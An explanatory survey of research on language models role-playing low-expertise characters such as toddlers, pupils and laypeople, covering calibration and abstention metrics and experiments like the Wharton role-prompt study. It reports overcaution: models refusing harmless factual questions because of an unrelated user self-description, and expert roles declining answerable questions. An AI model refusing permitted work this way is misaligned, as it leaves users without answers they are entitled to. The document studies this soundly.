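# Calibration and refusal in language models asked to role-play lower expertise

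## What it means to ask a model to know less

A large language model is a program that generates text, and it can write as almost anyone. A role prompt tells it to answer as a particular person or kind of person, such as a tax lawyer or a ship's cook. Researchers sometimes give a model a low-expertise role, that of someone who could answer far fewer questions correctly than the model can, such as a toddler, a pupil or an adult with no training in the subject. To play the role well, the model has to give wrong answers or say it doesn't know where such a person would, and presumably it should sound about as sure as that person would. A role may change the answers, the confidence or both, so it can also upset the model's calibration, which is the match between how confident it is and how often it is right.

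Suppose someone asks a model which gas plants take from the air to make their food. In this invented example, the default model, with no role assigned, answers carbon dioxide. When playing a layperson, it answers oxygen with no sign of doubt. When playing a four-year-old, it says it doesn't know. These replies illustrate three possible outcomes: a correct answer, an unhedged wrong answer and an abstention. An abstention is any response in which the model declines to answer, whatever reason it gives.

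A role does not guarantee a particular outcome. A model playing a four-year-old may answer "carbon dioxide" in baby talk, which imitates a child's speech but not a child's ignorance. When the model says "I don't know", it may be answering as a child would or declining to guess as a helpful assistant, and a simple count of abstentions does not distinguish the two.

Real replies also fall between the three. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tests a model instructed to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, and uses a screening prompt to sort the replies into four classes: refusals, correct answers, wrong answers that sound natural and confident, and wrong answers that contain a hint that the error is deliberate. The hint can be a "just kidding", a note with the real answer, or anything else that would let a careful reader tell. This task is easier than playing a layperson, since any wrong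 answer will do and the model need not work out what a layperson would know.

### Where the roles come from

Developers build these models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the result as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next word given the words so far. The writing includes novels, screenplays, interview transcripts and newspaper articles, where the next word depends a good deal on who is speaking, so a model predicts better if it can infer the speaker. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) accordingly defines a persona as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents.

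Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the same idea as a formula:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the conversation so far, and z is the speaker's state (beliefs, emotions, goals), which the training text never records outright. One can read the formula as first drawing a plausible speaker given the context, then drawing what that speaker would say. A role prompt adds to c and so narrows the range of speakers, but not by much. Kang and colleagues point out that a few traits leave most of an individual unspecified, and "fifth-grader" fits children who know very different things.

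Pretraining teaches a model how pupils write, but it also gives the model knowledge that it must set aside to play a low-expertise role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. The model has to be able to multiply to predict the rest.

In the second stage, post-training, developers turn this predictor of text into an assistant. They train it on dialogues between a user and a character whom Marks and colleagues call the Assistant, reinforcing helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses and discouraging inaccurate or harmful ones. Among other things, this stage trains away confident errors, which a low-expertise role often calls for. The finished model responds as the Assistant unless something changes its character. The usual way to do that is with the system prompt, a text that a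 developer places before the conversation and that often contains the role prompt.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested 275 roles on three open models. They used five system prompts per role and 240 questions, so each role yielded 1,200 responses, and a second model judged whether each response showed full, partial or no role-playing. When they compared the models' internal activity across roles, the default Assistant lay at one extreme of the main direction of variation, near the consultant and the reviewer and far from the bard and the ghost. For roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer, the models typically played the role while still describing themselves as AI. A response counted as full role-playing if the model assumed the role and never mentioned being an AI, so a model playing a toddler could explain photosynthesis and still come close to meeting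 that standard.

### Dialogue as role-play

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a dialogue system is always role-playing, even when no one has asked for a character. A hidden text at the start of the conversation describes a participant, perhaps a helpful and knowledgeable AI. The model continues the text in the way its training makes most plausible, so it produces what someone of that description would say. They distinguish the simulator (the model plus the procedure that samples words from it) from the characters it produces, and they attribute beliefs and intentions, if at all, to the characters.

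They add that the simulator is never fixed to one character, and compare this to the game of twenty questions. A model asked to "think of an object" doesn't pick one. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, a different object may turn up that fits those answers equally well. The same should be true of a simulated pupil. Whether this particular fifth-grader knows what a glacier is may be undetermined until the model answers.

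On this view, a model can say something false and still be playing its role correctly. If a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup names France, the 2018 winner, as champion, Shanahan and colleagues would say that it is playing a truthful, well-informed person from 2018. They distinguish this from plain invention and from playing a deceiver. They propose a behavioural check in which the answer is regenerated many times, since inventions vary widely in meaning while a "good faith" falsehood stays much the same.

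The layperson who answers "oxygen" fits none of these cases neatly, because the character is sincere and the model has the right answer. Marks and colleagues' comparison to an author fits better. When a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may believe it too, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. With a model, an experimenter can roughly distinguish the two by asking the same question without the role. If the model then answers correctly, the role probably caused the error.

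Researchers disagree about whether this picture survives post-training. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have only been pretrained, and said it was unclear how later fine-tuning affects their metaphor. Marks and colleagues think the picture largely survives, with the Assistant as one more character, though they are unsure how complete the account is. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for this view, reporting that directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training.

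Kang and colleagues argue that post-training gives a model a single voice and removes much of its ability to play someone else. In one of their tests, the model plays a traveller with a private list of wishes, and its partner opens by asking how it is doing. The human traveller and a base model both replied with a pleasantry. The post-trained model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, post-trained simulators expressed an average of between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per utterance, compared with 0.9 for people. These were fairly small open models given a short instruction, and the test concerns information in the prompt rather than knowledge from training, but a low-expertise role also requires a model to hold back what it has.

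### Why knowledge is harder to change than style

Models are good at sounding like children. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (2024), GPT-4o and Llama 3 played children of different ages without sample dialogue. Their utterances grew longer and their syntax more complex as the age of the role increased, as in CHILDES, a collection of real conversations between children and caregivers. A model can follow an instruction about style whatever the content.

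A model asked to know less still has all its knowledge, because that knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and a prompt doesn't change them. The model has to estimate the role's knowledge boundary, the line between what such a person could and could not know, and then answer without using anything beyond it.

Role prompts seldom give much detail about where the character's knowledge ends. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, asked models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil of 10 or 11, and added, "The student may not always answer correctly." The prompt didn't specify which answers should be wrong, and the models got nearly all of them right. A prompt in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), for playing a child of 7 to 11, deals mostly with manner. It asks the model to write short messages in simple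 words, sound curious or worried, and never sound like a lawyer. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) deliberately keeps its description of a weak student brief, to find out what a model takes a weak student to be.

A model's picture of the person it is asked to play can be wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to match texts to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 recognised the teenager's text in 33 of 36 trials, GPT-4o in 8 of 42 and DeepSeek V4 in 4 of 42. The weaker models seem to have read formal, hedged phrasing as a sign of age. I would treat this result only as a warning, because it covers one text by one teenager and tests whether models can recognise a writer rather than whether they can judge what 17-year-olds know.

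Even a model that correctly identifies the limits of its character's knowledge still has to stay within them. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this difficulty the competence paradox, because developers train a model to be broadly capable and to correct itself, and then someone asks it to be a partly ignorant learner. They argue that the model cannot "unknow" a solution method, so expert habits keep shaping its reasoning even when it plays a novice. In their view, a simulated student should apply an assigned misconception wherever it is relevant, make errors that follow from its stated gaps and stay stable when the question is reworded, and otherwise perform at its supposed level without random mistakes. Their argument is theoretical and they ran no experiment, but it shows why a low score is weak evidence of good role-play,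 since a model can make the right number of errors without making the ones its assigned gaps would cause.

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) uses the term "competence leakage" for the failure in which a simulated learner shows knowledge or reasoning beyond its assigned profile, for example by noticing a misconception it is supposed to hold.

A fuller description of the student may not fix this. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) argues that an enriched prompt still leaves the model acting as the student and suppressing what it knows, and proposes having the model predict the student's behaviour in the third person instead. Kang and colleagues are exploring a setup in which a separate supervising model estimates the probability that a person of the given background knows a fact and, with that probability, allows an answer that uses it. They concede that base models also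 struggle to set aside what they know, but report that these models reproduce many typical human errors, usually at a lower rate than people do.

### Who needs a model that knows less

Most of the demand for such role-play comes from education. Trainee teachers get little time with real pupils, and simulated ones let them practise without risk. Xu and colleagues work with such systems at Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. Yuan and colleagues warn of a "pedagogical placebo", in which the simulated pupil masters a hard concept after one hint and the trainee comes to believe that one hint is enough. According to a summary in *StudentSim* (2026), instructors also find simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from turn to turn.

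Test designers need to know how hard a question is before they use it, but trying it on real pupils is expensive. A simulated class could replace those trials if it got each question wrong as often as real pupils do, and it would hardly matter whether the simulated pupils talked like children. A teacher in training, by contrast, needs a single simulated pupil who keeps the same wrong idea through a whole conversation.

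Social scientists use models as stand-ins for survey respondents and study participants, and developers use them as simulated customers to test other models. A simulated customer that knows too much makes a product look easier to use than it is. In games and play settings, similarly, a character who is supposed to be nine should react like a nine-year-old. In *Lilo* (2026), children practised online conversation with simulated peers, and one girl noticed that the peers didn't comment when she used the word "empathetic". She told the interviewer that real children would have said it sounded grown-up.

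### The model's role and the user's identity

A prompt can also describe the user rather than assign the model a role. If the prompt says "I am a high-school student" instead of "You are a high-school student," the model's role is still that of a knowledgeable assistant. It may reasonably use simpler words for that user, but the facts should stay the same.

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user's self-description changes how accurately a model answers. They put first-person descriptions in front of factual questions from five datasets and gave them to six models, with a system prompt asking for objective, accurate answers. When the description was unrelated to the question, Claude Sonnet 3 fell from 88% to 60% correct on a set of trivia questions and from 40% to 18% on biomedical ones. The newer Claude Sonnet 3.5 hardly changed on the trivia but dropped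 from 53% to 44% on the biomedical set. Part of the loss comes from abstention, because declined answers were scored as wrong. For example, when a self-described safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, a model refused to assist with illegal activities.

Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description of the user had changed whether the model's answer was correct. In 868, the model claimed not to know something it had answered without the description. In 35, it took the user's identity for its own, so a fact about the user acted as an unintended role prompt. For example, when a user described as an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate, a gorge in Europe, the model replied that, as an orthodontist, its knowledge was focused on dentistry. Without the description, it had correctly answered the Danube.

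## Measuring confidence, error and refusal in a role

A role can lower a model's score by making it answer wrongly or by making it decline to answer. A score that counts declined questions as wrong, like the one Akpinar and colleagues used, combines the two effects and doesn't measure how sure the model was. Researchers have ways to measure error, refusal and confidence separately, but they developed most of them for models with no assigned role, and some of the results mean something different when the model is playing someone else.

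### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. To measure calibration, a researcher also needs a confidence for each answer, usually a number between 0 and 100%. If a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence to a batch of answers, about 70% of them are right. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy on the same questions, so a model that is 85% confident on average and right 60% of the time is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

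That average can hide large errors. Suppose a model answers 50 questions at 90% confidence and another 50 at 50%, and gets 35 right in each half. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, so its overconfidence is zero. Yet it is 20 points too sure in one half and 20 points not sure enough in the other. Expected calibration error (ECE) picks this up. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, write it as the expected gap between a confidence c and the chance that an answer given with that confidence is correct:

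ECE = E[ |P(correct | c) − c| ]

With a limited number of answers, researchers approximate this by sorting the answers into groups of similar confidence and averaging the gaps:

ECE ≈ Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total, and accₘ and confₘ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Both halves of the example have a gap of 20 points, so the ECE is 20 points. If a researcher put all 100 answers into one group, the ECE would be zero, so the ECE depends partly on how the answers are grouped.

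A low ECE doesn't mean that the confidence scores help identify the right answers. Xia and colleagues ran a simulation in which half of all answers were correct, and a method that assigned 50% confidence to every answer had an ECE of 0.00. A model playing a pupil who gets half the questions right could get the same ECE by claiming 50% confidence each time.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The simulated method that always assigned 50% had a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. Another simulated method based its confidence on each question's difficulty and ignored the answer, yet it reached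 an AUROC of 0.83 with almost no calibration error.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model how confident it is. The model generates this stated confidence as text, the same way it generates its answer. A researcher with access to the model's output probabilities can instead use the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers are "oxygen", this method gives a confidence of 70% for that answer. Xia and colleagues also list methods that train a separate classifier on the answers or on the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right.

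Stated confidence and token probability can differ widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared them on the same questions in small open models. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, five models got between 16% and 29% right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. For Llama-3.2-3B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.5 points by token probability and 62.5 by stated confidence. On four easier tests the difference was usually near zero or reversed, so stated confidence isn't always the worse measure. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

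The Llama result also shows why an unhedged answer is poor evidence of high confidence. The model got about 23% of the questions right, and since average overconfidence can't exceed the ECE, its token probabilities can't have averaged much above 31%. But it was answering with a letter, which can't express doubt. Similarly, a layperson who answers "oxygen" without hedging may be certain, or may be guessing on a test that asks for one word. Only a separate measure of confidence can distinguish certainty from guessing.

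Giving the model a role also changes what its answer probabilities estimate. Post-training rewards the default model for correct answers, so the probability it assigns to an answer can serve as a rough estimate of the chance that the answer is true. When the model plays a layperson, the probability it assigns to "oxygen" is closer to an estimate of the chance that a layperson would say "oxygen". That could be 95% even if the default model would almost never give this answer.

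Agreement across samples has the same ambiguity and a second one. A role prompt fits many different children, so the model may in effect play a different child in each sample. If it answers "oxygen" in seven of ten samples, it could be playing one child who is 70% sure, or a population in which seven in ten children are certain of "oxygen" and the other three are certain of something else.

Stated confidence seems to avoid this, because the character can simply report how sure it feels. But it matters who receives the question. Karmakar and Chatterjee collected it in a follow-up request, after the model had answered. If an experimenter did this with a simulated child and left the role prompt out of the follow-up, the number would come from the default model, judging an answer it might never have given. (Some experiments with expert and lay roles ask for a confidence without requiring an answer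 at all.)

A model may also fail to state its confidence as a usable number. Mistral-7B gave a confidence that a program could read in only 0.2% of replies to one wording of a sentiment test, though it did far better with most other wordings. A simulated toddler who is "super duper sure" would also give no usable number, and dropping such replies would bias the sample toward toddlers who answer with numbers. Calibration scores also depend on how they are calculated. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that how they normalised token probabilities shifted the ECE by an average of 14.9 points, more than many effects that an experimenter might attribute to a role.

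### Counting refusals

Three measures, which a study of models playing dead people introduced for role-play, keep refusals apart from errors:

abstention rate = replies that decline / all questions

answer rate = replies that give an answer / all questions

conditional accuracy = correct answers / replies that give an answer

The answer rate and the abstention rate need not add up to 100%. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes partial abstention, with the example "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." A simulated child might write, "I'm only four, but is it carbon dioxide?" This reply both declines and answers correctly. Counting it only as an abstention makes the child look suitably ignorant, while counting it only as an answer leaves the refusal unrecorded. A child who ignores the question and talks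 about a dog neither answers nor abstains. Wen and colleagues class such a reply as a failure to follow instructions, so it lowers the answer rate without raising the abstention rate.

Studies define abstention differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as an abstention if it avoids answering directly, which includes expressing uncertainty, adding caveats or answering only part of the question. Its judge, a small language model, classified 88% of a hand-labelled sample correctly. Under this broad definition, a model playing a hesitant child who then gives the right answer could count as abstaining, while a program that only searches for the right answer would mark the same reply as fully correct.

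Wen and colleagues distinguish refusals that arise from the question (it may have no answer), from the model's knowledge, and from human values, as when an answer could cause harm. All three are reasons for the assistant itself to refuse. A low-expertise role adds another reason, that the character wouldn't know the answer, and it applies even to questions that are answerable, harmless and easy for the model.

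### A worked example

Suppose a model with no assigned role answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. When asked to play a child, it declines 30 of the questions and answers the other 70. It states 90% confidence in 40 of those answers and 80% in the other 30.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 40 | 24 | 60.0% | 30.0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 11 | 36.7% | 43.3 points |

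The abstention rate is 30%, the answer rate is 70%, and the conditional accuracy is 35 out of 70, or 50%. Average confidence is (40 × 90% + 30 × 80%) / 70, which comes to 85.7%, so the child is overconfident by 35.7 points. The ECE is

(40/70) × 30.0 + (30/70) × 43.3 = 35.7 points.

It equals the overconfidence here because the child is too sure in both groups, so no errors cancel.

If declined questions count as wrong, accuracy falls from 80% to 35%. Of the 30 questions the child declined, the default model gets 24 right, so refusals account for 24 of the 45 lost points. The default model gets 56 of the other 70 right and the child only 35, so wrong answers account for the remaining 21. The default model's accuracy is 80% on both the declined and the answered questions, so the refusals aren't concentrated on questions that are hard for the model. They might still be concentrated on questions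 that would be hard for a child, but we can't tell from the default model's score.

The child's confidence is somewhat informative. Its AUROC is about 0.61, because the child is right more often when it claims 90% than when it claims 80%. Someone who knew how often it was right at each level could read 90% as 60% and 80% as 37%, which would be perfectly calibrated. Taken at face value, the child's numbers are worse than claiming 50% every time, with a Brier score of 0.37 against 0.25.

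Refusals can also improve the ECE without any change to the answers. If an experimenter recorded the 30 refusals as incorrect answers with 0% confidence, that group would have no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE over all 100 questions would fall to 25 points.

### Calibrated to the world or to children

Measured against the facts, the simulated child in this example is badly overconfident. But the experimenter asked the model to imitate a child. Suppose that real children of this age, given the same questions, decline the same 30, get half of the rest right and rate themselves 85.7% sure on average. Then the simulation matches them, including their overconfidence. Correcting its stated confidence to 60% and 37% would bring the ECE to zero but make it a worse imitation of a child.

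To judge calibration to the world, a researcher compares the role's confidence with its own accuracy, which requires only an answer key. To judge faithfulness, the researcher compares the role's accuracy and confidence with those of children who have answered the same questions and rated how sure they were. If those children got 50% right and reported 60% confidence, the simulated child would be too confident by both standards, 35.7 points above its own accuracy and 25.7 points above the children's confidence.

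The second comparison needs to be made question by question, because matching averages aren't enough. A simulated class could get half the questions right and claim 85.7% confidence while missing the easy questions and solving the hard ones. Yuan and colleagues raised this problem about scores, and it also applies to confidence.

An ECE reported for a low-expertise role is therefore hard to interpret without human data. It may rise because the role lowered the model's accuracy but not its confidence, which is a success only if real people with that expertise would have been just as confident. It may also rise because the model kept answering correctly but reported low confidence. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it can't distinguish an overconfident character from an underconfident one, whereas the overconfidence measure can because it is signed.

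### How readily models decline without a role

To attribute a refusal to a role, a researcher needs to know how often the default model refuses. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and some lacked a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about a drug dosed at 5 mg per kilogram. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set with missing information. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones in the same family.

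Training two models to reason at length before answering made them abstain 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Adding a system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention in both kinds of model. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the system prompt's effect matters for role experiments because text placed before the conversation can change the abstention rate without describing any person.

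More recent figures come from a benchmark of factual questions that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its main score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and leaves refusals at zero. A test without that penalty, as Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out at the launch, gives developers a reason to train models that attempt every question. The firm also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, for which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, gives this formula:

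hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. In November 2026 it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate on the benchmark's own page was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Rates can change quickly between one company's models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on the benchmark's earlier edition.

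A model can have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the benchmark, gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong and give partial answers or decline on about 9%. That makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%. It guesses about as readily as the two OpenAI models when it lacks the answer, but it lacks the answer on only a fifth of the questions. A model can also have a low rate without wide knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

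The formula's result means something different when a model plays a role. The child in the worked example has 35 wrong answers and 30 refusals, so its rate is 54%, almost the same as GPT-6.2 Sol's. Artificial Analysis treats a refusal as an admission of ignorance, but the default model knows the answers to 24 of the 30 questions the child declined, so most of the child's refusals are part of the role-play.

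### Refusals that come from the answer options

The list of permitted answers can also produce refusals. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems and asked them to judge whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Every problem had a definite answer, but when the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, with its accuracy on one set of problems falling from 61.9% to 23.2%.

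The wording of the "Unknown" option hardly mattered. When Ling and colleagues replaced it with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose those words nearly as often, and one reply described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Relabelling the options A, B and C also made little difference.

Ling and colleagues reran the problems on which the models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option, to find out whether the models could have answered them. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the abstentions reflect a bias rather than an inability, but the result supports a weaker version of that claim. If the models knew some answers and guessed the rest, 66% would mean they knew about a third. The models had scored 79.4% on the full set without the extra option, so they were choosing "Unknown" on problems they found harder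 than average, and some of the abstentions probably reflected real doubt.

It is also unclear how many of these replies are abstentions. In logic problems of this kind, "unknown" can be an answer, meaning that the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, and it is the correct answer to some problems in both source datasets. When asked to explain their choice, the models attributed at least 94.6% of these replies to the problem being unanswerable rather than to their own inability. A model that wrongly concludes that the premises are insufficient has made a logical error rather than declined to answer. However, according to a separate classifier, in 40.6% of the cases the model's written reasoning had reached the right conclusion before it chose "Unknown", so mistaken logic doesn't explain all of them.

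An experimenter who gives a simulated child the option to answer "I don't know" should therefore give it to the default model too. If the default model in the worked example declined 20 questions when given that option, the role might explain only 10 of the child's 30 refusals.

This effect is weaker on ordinary exam questions. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" to four sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each, the models chose it at most 7.4% of the time, and at most 1% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions. If a model declines almost none of these questions without a role but a third of them when playing a toddler, the extra option alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

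## Toddlers, children and laypeople on exam questions

Early experiments with simulated children measured how well a model performed at each age but provided little information about how often it declined to answer. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) asked models to act as people of different ages, including 2, 4, 7, 13 and 20. One test was a two-armed bandit, a game in which the player has ten turns to choose between two slot machines and work out which pays more. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, played 12,000 games at each age. Its winnings rose with the simulated age up to 20 and did not change significantly from 20 to 60.

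To see how the play differed, the researchers fitted this formula to the choices:

P(choose machine 1) = Φ(β₁V + β₂RU)

V is the difference between the two machines' estimated payouts, RU is the difference in how uncertain those estimates are, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. A player with a high β₁ sticks with the machine that has paid better, while one with a high β₂ tries the machine it knows less about. As the simulated age rose from 2 to 20, β₁ rose slightly and β₂ fell slightly. Psychologists have found the same trend in people, with children exploring more than adults.

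The payouts in this game change every time, so the model can't have learned them beforehand. With an exam question, the model may already be able to give the right answer before it takes on a role. Salewski and colleagues tested this case with experts instead of children, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A simulated expert in the question's own subject scored highest, followed by experts in related subjects and then experts in unrelated fields. But the experiment had no condition without a role, so we can't tell whether the right expertise raised the score or the wrong expertise lowered it. With ChatGPT, neutral roles such as "student" and "average person" did about as well as the related experts, which suggests that unrelated expertise lowered the score.

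The procedure also hid refusals. For Vicuna, the researchers took whichever of the four answer letters had the highest probability, so the model couldn't decline. They asked ChatGPT the same question up to ten times until it produced a letter. In two of the four subject groups, they had to discard only 178 of about 250,000 questions, but a question that ChatGPT declined nine times and then answered would count as answered.

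Their largest age effect came from a task that depends heavily on style. ChatGPT described car models while role-playing people of different ages, and a separate image classifier used the descriptions to identify photographs. The classifier got about 4% right with the 2-year-old's descriptions and 54.9% with the 20-year-old's. The 2-year-old described one off-road vehicle as "a big car that goes vroom vroom", which is convincing for that age but fits many cars. Descriptions this vague would lower the score whether or not the model had set aside anything it knew.

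Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, chose questions that young children get wrong for a known reason. In one task, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child is asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they don't yet separate what Maxi believes from what they know. Most children get it right by four and a half. In a second task, a candy box turns out to hold pencils, and the child has to say what a twin sister will think is inside. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played 1,296 children aged one to six in conversation with a parent.

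Accuracy generally rose with the simulated age, and the replies grew longer and more complex. On the chocolate task, though, GPT-4 had a high share of correct answers even when it played a one-year-old. One simulated one-year-old gave the right answer in baby talk, "Cup-cup! Choco!" The researchers counted replies such as "I don't know!" separately and left them out when calculating the share of correct answers. GPT-4 rarely gave such replies except when it played one-year-olds.

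GPT-4 imitated each age better when it first explained, as an expert in child development, how children come to understand other minds. But its answers didn't always match the explanation. In one conversation, a simulated two-year-old correctly said "Cupboard!", and the model added a note that a child this young would expect Maxi to look where the chocolate was last left. That reasoning leads to the wrong answer, the drawer, so the child's correct answer was apparently an error in the imitation.

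Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, called the earlier paper's title a "semantic shortcut" because the experiment tested simulated characters, not the model. On this view, "the model cannot play a one-year-old" only means that nobody has yet found a prompt that makes it do so. This is a fair caution about negative results, but it makes inability almost impossible to prove.

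### The Wharton experiment

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) found in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* that adding a role didn't improve accuracy on 2,410 factual questions compared with using no role. In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton business school report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) extended this to much harder questions and to roles that should know less. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

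The questions came from two multiple-choice exams. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the field get 65% of them right, and skilled non-experts with full use of the web get 34%. The other 300 questions came from the engineering, law and chemistry sections of MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, giving 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on the MMLU-Pro questions. The prompts included a baseline with no role, eight expert roles and three low-expertise roles. The table gives the differences that Basil and colleagues report for the low-expertise roles.

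| Role | Prompt | Accuracy compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | "You are a layperson with no special training in this subject." | Lower for o4-mini on GPQA Diamond and for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro |
| Young child | "a young child who thinks they understand the world" but "sometimes mixes things up" | Lower for o4-mini and 9.8 points higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both on GPQA Diamond |
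| Toddler | "a 4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese" | Lower for o4-mini and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro |

An article in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, says that the toddler prompt reduced accuracy in four of the six models, so the table omits at least one loss. Basil and colleagues' online summary gives the size of the gain but not of the losses, so it doesn't show whether o4-mini's loss with the toddler prompt was small or large.

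The gain has a confidence interval of 2.9 to 16.4 points and a p-value of 0.005. Basil and colleagues call it a quirk of one model, but it could also be luck. Three roles, six models and two exams make 36 comparisons with the baseline. If no role had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this extreme in either direction would be about one in six.

Expert roles did little to improve accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, none of them reliably beat the baseline. On MMLU-Pro, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved, for example by 8.9 points as an engineering expert. The clearest effect of expert roles was on refusals. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in the wrong field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question (42%), usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. If the researchers scored those refusals as wrong,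 accuracy in that role could not have exceeded 58%.

It is odd that the misplaced expert is the role they single out for refusing, when the layperson prompt disclaims any training at all. A possible explanation is that an expert role names a field, and the model treats that field as the limit of its job, much as a shop's support assistant turns away questions about anything but the shop. The self-described orthodontist in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, whose question about the Danube got a reply about dentistry, looks like the same mistake. (Roles that name only a social identity can produce refusals too, although they give no information about expertise.)

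### Why the scores fell

Basil and colleagues wanted to know whether roles help people get correct answers, so they describe a lower score as harm. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the report, told Knowledge at Wharton that a lawyer and a doctor would both know the capital of the UK, so the role shouldn't matter for an established fact. That is sensible for two educated adults, but a toddler wouldn't know the capital, so anyone who wants a faithful portrayal of a toddler would want the lower score.

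By that standard, a statistically significant drop is a weak result. Skilled non-experts with the web get 34% on GPQA Diamond, and guessing among its four options gives 25%, so a layperson without the web should score near that range. A real four-year-old couldn't read the questions and probably wouldn't choose a letter. Comparing each model with its own baseline doesn't show how close it came to these levels. On easier material, the gap between simulated and real people can be obvious, as with Balog and Bakken's simulated pupils, who got nearly everything right.

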